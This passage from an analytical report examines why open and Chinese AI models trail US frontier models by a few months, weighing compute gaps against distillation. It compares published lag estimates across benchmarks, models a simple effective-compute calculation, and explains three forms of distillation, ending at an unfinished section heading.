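Patents gave little protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret. OpenAI similarly kept information secret when it hid o1's chains of thought.

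Company secrets do not last long either. Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) found, using data from 100 American firms, that rivals generally learned of a company's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they learned in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked.

These figures on imitation costs and leaks support the copying explanation less than they seem to. A company with only a tenth of the leader's budget could not stay in the race by saving a third of the cost. (The saving on research alone was presumably larger, because Mansfield's costs include factories and marketing, which an imitator has to pay for too.) Information that takes a year to leak also can't explain a lag of about four months, unless leaks are much faster in AI than they were in industry in the 1980s or the followers had already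 begun work on the same thing. Both are plausible, since anyone can question a new AI model on the day it goes on sale, and several developers were working on reasoning before o1 appeared.

Mansfield's explanation for the cases where imitation cost as much as invention also supports the opposing argument. The reason was often that the innovator had built up better know-how by making related products, and its patents did not reveal that know-how.

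### The case for compute and skill

Many followers have far fewer chips than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways in which a developer might make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. It could invent better methods faster than the leaders, reproduce the methods they invent, or use their models, mainly by training on the outputs. Only its own inventions could take it past the leaders, although catching up by other means would make it easier to overtake them later.

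None of these closes the gap unless it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method halves the compute that everyone needs, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips still has a tenth of the leader's effective resources. Much of what people describe as catching up is progress that helps the leader at least as much as the follower.

A shortage of chips forces a follower's researchers to economise, and it may make them bolder in trying new ideas, because a failed small training run wastes less than a failed enormous one. But testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes chips, and the leaders have more. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, the laws that predict how performance improves with scale, and reasoning models. It thinks developers with more compute are, if anything, more likely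 to find the next important method.

Some inventions also save more compute the more of it a developer uses. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer used compute 6.3 times as efficiently in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficiently in a run 30 times as large. If other inventions do the same, a method everyone knows still benefits the biggest developer most. These experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, so the exact numbers are not a reliable guide to the gains at that scale.

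Reproducing the leader's methods has a similar weakness as an explanation, because knowledge flows in both directions. Leading developers read followers' papers and can examine their open models, and researchers move both ways. Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower understood a new method on the day it came out, it might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. As a rough guide to how much companies gain from one another's research, Epoch AI cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when others working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. That gain is useful, but it seems unlikely to make up for having 90% fewer chips.

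Training on the leader's outputs helps the follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" but does not close it. A follower could save much more if it wanted only a few narrow skills, but would save less if it wanted everything the leader's model can do. The leader could also keep its best model to itself.

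Epoch AI therefore accepts that copying matters, though it thinks compute matters more. It also suggests that the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has. The evidence for this is weak. Both gaps have barely changed, so it's hard to tell whether one controls the other, and Epoch AI's compute figures are mostly for single training runs because it lacks good data on companies' total compute.

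### What the followers have invented

Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" the progress of Chinese laboratories, whose research American researchers recognise as original. He agreed that these laboratories are short of compute. Alibaba, one of the richest, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

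Chan's examples are mostly ways of doing more with fewer chips. Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, takes a lot of computation in long documents. DeepSeek developed a version that needs less, called sparse attention, and Zhipu AI then adopted it. Moonshot AI built a hybrid design that can handle up to a million tokens with much less computing and memory. It also made a version of its Kimi K2 model that is much cheaper to run because it works with four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. American developers are pursuing low-precision arithmetic too, but Chan says that efficiency is more central to Chinese research because the companies have little choice.

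This is good evidence that the followers are skilled, but weaker evidence about why they stay close, because the Chinese companies published these inventions and the leaders are free to use them. Several of the inventions do more to cut the cost of running a model than to improve its capabilities. The followers' skill may matter more than any one invention, since people who can redesign attention can also work out what a rival has probably done.

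Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, suggests that some of them distil because China lacks America's large industry selling expert-written training data. Independent companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax use American models as a shortcut. Laboratories inside large companies, such as Alibaba's and ByteDance's, need the shortcut less because they can draw on data from the rest of the business. If it were closed off, Interconnected expects a "temporary setback" for the companies that depend on it, followed by the growth of a Chinese data industry. Interconnected also noted that nobody had publicly caught the big companies' laboratories distilling. The American agencies named Alibaba two months later, which weakens the distinction between the two groups, though a company can distil without needing to.

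### Why copying takes skill

The two explanations overlap because a follower needs skill to copy. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows about the subject. In one psychology experiment it cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant.

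Companies build this capacity mainly by doing their own research, which produces new knowledge and also makes them better able to use other people's. A company that neglects a field early on may be unable to enter it later, because it can no longer tell which outside developments matter. Hiring one well-informed person doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside work and explain it to their colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. When a field is changing fast and nobody knows in advance who will need a piece of news, Cohen and Levinthal think it is better for many employees to follow outside developments themselves.

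Epoch AI takes MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's heavy spending on experiments as a sign that copying has not replaced research. But if Cohen and Levinthal are right, a company that intended to copy would also need to run many experiments, both to recognise which of the leader's ideas were important and to make them work in its own models, so heavy research spending is compatible with either explanation.

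Companies also differ in how well they use outside knowledge. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American firms, but apparently only when the innovation was based on technology from outside the company. Much of that technology was presumably open to American firms too, so access alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

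### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how compute and copying might combine to produce a lag of a few months. It uses effective compute, which is the amount of physical compute multiplied by how efficiently a developer's methods and data use it. A developer that doubles its chips and one that halves the compute it needs have increased their effective compute by the same factor. If capability depends on effective compute, the lag is the time the leader's effective compute takes to grow by the factor that separates the two developers:

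lag in months = 12 × log(*C* / *E*) / log(*G*)

Here *C* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, *E* is the efficiency the follower reaches by copying, divided by the leader's, and *G* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Without copying, the follower is 12 months behind. If copying makes it four times as efficient as the leader, the gap in effective compute shrinks to a factor of 10 / 4 = 2.5, and the lag falls to about 4.8 months. The tenfold compute gap is roughly Epoch AI's figure, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

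*E* has to be an advantage over the leader. A follower that perfectly reproduced all the leader's methods, and gained nothing else, would only be as efficient as the leader, so *E* would be 1 and the follower would still be 12 months behind. This is Epoch AI's condition again. Outputs matter more than papers in this calculation because papers can at best make a follower's methods as good as the leader's, whereas outputs let the follower benefit from computing the leader has already paid for.

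Published estimates can replace the invented growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four of them and gets about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of about 12.5 times a year. The table applies this rate and several others to the same follower, with a tenth of the compute and a fourfold gain from copying.

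| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag without copying | Lag with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | low end of Epoch AI's range | 10× | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 12.5× | 10.9 months | 4.3 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 50× | 7.1 months | 2.8 months |
| 50× | high end of Epoch AI's range | 250× | 5.0 months | 2.0 months |

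The newest estimate gives a lag of about 4.3 months, close to the four months that Epoch AI measured for open models in early 2026. The agreement is partly luck, because the fourfold gain was an assumption. Tadepalli's figure also mainly reflects the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, but the calculation is about training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which would make the lag about three months with copying and eight without.

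The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, about 60× per year. It tracks the model that has used the least compute so far to reach each level of capability. Followers can reach a given level with little compute by using existing models, so this rate is a poor measure of how fast the leader is improving, and the table leaves it out.

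In every row, copying removes 60% of the lag. The growth rate changes the number of months removed but not the share, which depends only on the compute gap and the gain from copying. Faster growth also shortens the lag without bringing the follower any closer in capability, because the leader covers the same distance in less time.

The shortest lags in the table would be hard to achieve by distillation. A follower can't start collecting answers until it has access to the leader's model, and a full training run might then take three months. It could move faster by using the answers to fine-tune a base model it had already trained, so a very short lag would suggest that the follower had done much of the work before the leader's release.

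### Where the explanations part

Few people accept one explanation and reject the other entirely. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on companies that distil, say that Chinese developers make genuine advances of their own. Epoch AI, which gives most weight to compute, thinks distillation could make a follower several times as efficient. They disagree about how much each factor contributes, partly because they don't know how long the lag is.

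Running the calculation backwards shows how efficient a follower must be, relative to the leader, for a given lag. With a tenfold compute gap and Tadepalli's growth rate, a follower four months behind must be about 4.3 times as efficient, and one eight months behind only 1.9 times. At eleven months, the shortage of chips would account for the whole lag. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suspects that the four-month figure is too short. If it were right, China should by then have had a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the group thinks it did not. A longer lag would leave less extra efficiency for copying to explain, so anyone who believes that China is far behind has less reason to think that distillation is helping it keep up.

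The size of the compute gap is uncertain too. Chan lists smuggled chips and compute rented abroad among the likely reasons Chinese laboratories stay close. If hidden chips raised a follower's compute from a tenth of the leader's to a quarter, it would need to be only about 1.7 times as efficient to stay four months behind. Uncounted hardware might then explain some of what looks like successful copying or clever engineering.

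Any remaining efficiency advantage could come from the leader's outputs or from the follower's own ideas, and it's impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributes. The American agencies do not estimate the gain from distillation, and Epoch AI describes its own estimate of "several times" as a weak guess. Wildeford and Bearman concede that the effect is "unclear and disputed". They explain that another model's answers can interact unpredictably with the rest of a follower's training, and that the resulting model doesn't always improve.

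The views also differ on how much unwritten know-how AI research requires. If it requires a lot, answers from Claude or GPT won't much help a company without experienced researchers, and the followers that stay close must have built up that experience themselves. If most of the work has become routine, chips and access to a strong model to learn from might be enough. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI don't show which view is right, because they have both the experience and the access. A better test would be a newcomer with plenty of chips, full use of the leaders' models and very little research experience. If copying keeps followers close, such a company should catch up quickly.

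## How long the lag is and what benchmarks miss

Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from about two months to eight or more, mostly because people compared different models on different tests.

### How to calculate a lag

A follower's lag is the time between its release and that of the first leading model that scored at least as high. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculated this lag for open-weight models in June 2026 using the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhipu AI's new GLM-5.2 had the best score of any open model, 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach 51, had come out 3.4 months earlier. By June, however, the best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 60.

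GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months and nine points behind. The lag in months depends only on when a closed model first reached 51, while the gap in points measures how much closed models had improved since then. Fable 5 came out a week before GLM-5.2. If Anthropic had held it back until July, the gap in mid-June would have been smaller but the lag would have been the same. The commentator thezvi made a similar point in *On Kimi K3* about the model Moonshot AI released that July. He thought it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

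A lag also grows by a day every day until the next open model arrives. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. On that scale, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Lags measured on release day are therefore shorter than averages over several months.

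Looking backwards in this way also hides how long some leads last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind because it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was fairly new. But it also passed the original Fable 5, released on 9 June. If no other open model had caught up with Fable 5 sooner, its lead had lasted 148 days. The second figure is the kind that shows how long a model stays ahead, but nobody can calculate it for today's best model until an open model catches up.

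### Putting different tests on one scale

Developers and testers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, so most estimates start by combining many results into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, borrows a technique from school examinations called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. CAISI (2026) gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

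*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty should succeed half the time. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by about ten. In its spring 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

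Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as models improve. The index can then compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. The units are arbitrary, and the scale is set so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

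Small errors on such a scale can change the estimated lag by months. In Epoch AI's list from May 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). Measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release, K2.6 was five months behind. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would be matched with GPT-5 instead, and the lag would exceed eight months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3.

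The choice of scale can matter just as much. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024, the longest lag in yaroslavvb's series. But in Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, the first closed model at V3's level appears to be o1-preview, released about three and a half months earlier than V3.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI's two most recent estimates of the general lag between open and closed models both use the ECI. In October 2025, Epoch found an average lag of three months, or about 7 ECI points, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the analysis for the months since January 2026 and found a slightly larger gap.

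CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, partly using tests that developers can't see. Its July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found the Zhipu AI model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has so far published estimates only for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, starting with *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI restricted to cyber tests and found that Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached at least half a year earlier.

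Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. The estimate uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete on half its attempts.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | open and closed models, ECI | 3 months |
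| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | open and closed models, ECI | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and closed models, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, four fields | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | open and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
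| September 2026 | Epoch AI | open and closed models, assembling furniture from photographs | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

The shortest lags come from general indexes, and most of the longer ones from government testers or narrower skills.

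### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them or on very similar tasks, by accident or on purpose. The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on each kind. It recorded the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open model crossing it, with thresholds every five percentage points on most benchmarks. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 was the first open model to cross several thresholds, 4.3 months after o1-preview became the first closed model to do so. About 110 such measurements gave a current lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

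The obvious explanation for the longer lags on private benchmarks is that developers tune their models to the public ones. Training on another model's answers may have a similar effect, if it helps more with familiar kinds of question than with new ones. But subject matter may explain some of the difference, since the longest lags were on the three reasoning benchmarks, all of which were private.

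Several flaws in the data probably exaggerate the lag on private benchmarks, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and closed models may have been exposed to questions from ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, when testers ran the models through the companies' APIs. Both would make closed models reach a given score sooner. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the score. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky result.

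CAISI's tests avoid some of these problems because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Programming scores are more informative than mathematics scores, because V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both solve nearly all the mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both.

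Secrecy is only part of the explanation. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public, scoring an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. DeepSeek's report did not include that benchmark. A developer has most reason to tune for the tests it expects customers to look at, and it can leave out results that make its model look weak.

### Long tasks and everyday use

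AISI's two sets of cyber tests gave different lags for GLM-5.2. On the first, a set of 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of code, it did about as well as closed models four months older. The second set consists of simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

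GLM-5.2's estimated lag varies widely across these tests. Zhipu AI placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it less than two months behind. The lag is 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index, about four on AISI's short tasks and CAISI's cyber tests, six on CAISI's overall score, and nearly seven on AISI's long attacks.

Kimi K3 showed a similar pattern a month later. On an Artificial Analysis ranking, it beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes also gave it 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most capable models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker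 chose, and K3 managed none. It did complete "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, which no earlier open model in AISI's published results had done.

Long tasks don't always produce a long lag. Mozilla's 4.4-month lag also comes from tasks that can take hours, mostly without an opponent to defeat or a network to search. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that Moonshot AI's newer model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. That is a lag of four or five months, depending on whether one counts to K3.1 Pro's launch in October or to the release of its weights in November.

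Everyday work is harder to score. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran leading models on four recent benchmarks of programming, research and office work, and Kimi K3 came out ahead of Fable 5. Staff at their research firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable 5 for their daily jobs. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work. One firm's preference proves little, but this one went against the scores its own researchers had just published.

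Models use different amounts of computing per answer, which complicates these comparisons. According to thezvi, Moonshot AI reported K3's benchmark results only at maximum effort, where it typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests. He guessed that K3 was really about six months behind, and at least four.

### Models that leaders have not released

Every estimate so far starts from a public release or announcement, but the leader had the capability earlier. If both developers wait before releasing, then

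true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They suppose that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Both delays are longer than most of the lags in Raschka's list. If the delay was 114 days, Fable 5's lead grows from the public 148 days to 262, or nearly nine months, minus however long Moonshot AI held K3.1 Pro before releasing it.

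In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. An index of publicly available models would miss this version. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that openly available models now had similar hacking abilities. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in warning about rivals' safeguards, but Barry's independent estimate of the lag is similar. If Mythos had finished training by mid-February, Anthropic's lead in hacking ability was almost two months longer than the public dates suggest.

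We mostly don't know how long followers wait between finishing training and releasing a model. Moonshot AI planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model, but it doesn't say when training ended. If a Chinese company releases as soon as it can while an American company spends months on safety testing, the gap between them will look smaller than it is.

Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, so they can't by themselves explain why open models now seem to catch up faster. If the delay really has fallen from 218 days to 114, the leaders' true lead has shrunk by more than release dates show. But two models, one with an assumed date, are weak evidence for a trend. Leaders may also have stronger models that they never intend to sell.

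### Open against closed, and China against the United States

Chinese companies now make the best open models, so commentators often treat the open–closed lag and the China–US lag as the same thing. Restricting the 17-benchmark comparison to Chinese open models barely changed its results from July 2024 onward, but before then the Chinese lag was clearly longer. In July 2024 Meta, an American company, released Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts 71 days behind the closed frontier.

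The lag between countries can still differ from the lag between open and closed models. The best American open model in December 2026 was Amazon Ergo, and Raschka finds it 177 days behind the closed leaders, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba sells some models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API, so they count when comparing countries but not when comparing open models with closed ones. The relevant dates also differ, because a Chinese model competes with American ones from the day customers can use it, but outsiders can run it themselves only after its weights are released.

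AISI tracks the open–closed lag because it indicates how long defenders have before anyone can run a dangerous capability without the developer's safeguards. The China–US lag matters more to governments worried about national rivalry. Neither lag fully measures how quickly capabilities spread between developers, because some of the closest followers are closed American companies. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model about every 51 days since late 2025, and both comparisons leave out how quickly each company matches the other.

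Much of the argument over whether China has caught up comes from mixing these measures. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and seven after GPT-5.6 Sol, but disputes that its scores mean it caught up. K3 ranked just below both on Artificial Analysis, so the usual calculation puts it at most 37 days behind. Raschka's scale, which counts from the release of the weights, gives 95 days.

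A third kind of figure is the percentage difference in scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind US models in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. This percentage can shrink simply because the leading models have few questions left to get right, and it can't be converted into months without knowing how fast those models are improving.

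### Whether the lag has changed since January 2025

How much the lag appears to have shrunk depends heavily on the starting month. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind the frontier. DeepSeek released R1 only weeks after V3, in January 2025, and in the 17-benchmark comparison open models were closer to the frontier around then than at any time before or since. The lag therefore falls sharply in a series that begins with V3 but has little room to fall in one that begins with R1.

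Estimates of the lag differ even for R1. Raschka counts 130 days, but Cloutier and colleagues found that the original R1 still fell 12 points short of o1-preview on their combined score. By their measure, an open model closed this gap only in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. Open models have since caught up faster on the same measure, matching Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after six. Raschka's figures also fall, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, although Mozilla found a gap of only five ECI points on 1 September 2026.

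The lag in cyber skills has a clearer history. AISI measured it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in July 2026, and said in December that it had "broadly held". On private benchmarks the lag grew after R1, at least until the spring of 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. CAISI's estimates, which use some private tests, fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2.

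The lag on general public benchmarks has probably stayed between two and five months since R1, with some sign of shortening in late 2026. In cyber, the lag shortened and then levelled off. Nobody has published enough results on private tests since mid-2026 to show whether the lag on them is still growing.

Extrapolating any of these trends is risky. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the open–closed lag on the Intelligence Index, which put the lag at zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the date seriously, and on 3 December Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. When Dborin repeated the exercise with 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months, and much of the apparent catching up was in coding. Mozilla's data can be extrapolated in a similar way. Open models' task lengths double every 3.9 months and closed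 models' every 5.5, and at those rates open models would draw level in about 11 months.

A single tester could settle most of this by writing a large set of private tasks, including some that take days, and running every leading open and closed model on them with the same token budget. The tester would have to keep the tasks unchanged for a couple of years and record when each model finished training, including unreleased models. It would also have to count leads that no follower had yet closed, since leaving them out makes the typical lead look shorter than it is. CAISI comes closest, with private tests and fixed budgets, but its published comparisons use release dates and cover only a few Chinese models.

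## How much capability passes through a model's outputs

A model trained on a leading model's answers usually picks up some of its abilities and misses others, and experiments since 2023 give a fair idea of which ones. American officials and several prominent researchers disagree about how far a company like Moonshot AI or Alibaba would fall behind without those answers, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

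### Three forms of distillation

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave distillation its name in 2015. Their method trains a student to match its teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*</sup>

*T* is called the temperature, and raising it softens the probabilities, or brings them closer together. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra a score of 5, Sydney 3 and Melbourne 2. If these were the only options, their probabilities would be 84%, 11% and 4% at a temperature of 1, and 63%, 23% and 14% at a temperature of 2. A student trained on the second set learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. It could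 not learn the ranking of the mistakes from the right answer alone.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give the standard formula for the error that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − *α*) × *H*(right answer, student) + *α* × KL(softened teacher, softened student)

*H* is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and *α* sets how much matching the teacher counts. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, so the student has a long list of probabilities to learn from at every position in a text. To get that list, a developer needs the teacher's weights or an API that reveals all the probabilities.

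The second form, fine-tuning on written answers, needs only ordinary use of the teacher. The student practises predicting the teacher's answer *y* to a question *x*, one token at a time:

loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*<sub>student</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub>, given *x* and the tokens before *y*<sub>t</sub>)

Each answer shows which tokens the teacher produced but not how likely the alternatives were. If the follower collected enough answers to the same question, it could estimate those probabilities from how often each token appeared. Text can therefore in principle teach the student the same thing as the probabilities themselves, but it takes far more text to do so.

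In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher scores every token:

score<sub>t</sub> = log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub>) − log *p*<sub>student</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub>)

Both probabilities depend on the question and on what the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is about −3.9, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 90%, the score is about +0.6. This feedback is much more detailed than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which often gives a single reward for a whole answer. It also covers situations that result from the student's own mistakes. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write, and in practice that usually requires the teacher's weights. With a closed model, a follower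 can still ask for a grade or a written criticism of the student's attempt, but this feedback is much cruder.

| Form | What the teacher supplies | Access needed | Usual place in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | a probability for every possible next token | weights, or an API that reveals all the probabilities | pretraining or later, mostly with a company's own models |
| Fine-tuning on answers | written text, ideally with the reasoning | ordinary use | mid-training and supervised fine-tuning |
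| On-policy distillation | a score for each token the student writes | weights, or an API that scores supplied text | after fine-tuning, with or instead of some reinforcement learning |

Leading developers routinely distil their own models. Meta distilled some of its Llama 4 models from a much larger one while that model was still being trained, so the smaller models were trained on as much data as the large one. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled versions of its larger ones, and notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require factual recall.

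A follower that can only buy access to a closed model mostly uses the second form. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that developers use the answers in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, where they give the model its first examples of how to reason. These stages also teach it the teacher's turns of phrase, which Lambert thinks is why some Chinese models say that they are Claude. This suggests that those models were trained on Claude's answers, but they could also have picked up the habit in pretraining, because the web contains a lot of Claude's writing.

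Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation in the later stages of training, often with several teachers. They can train these teachers themselves or download them, so they do not need access to a closed model at this stage.

### What students have learned

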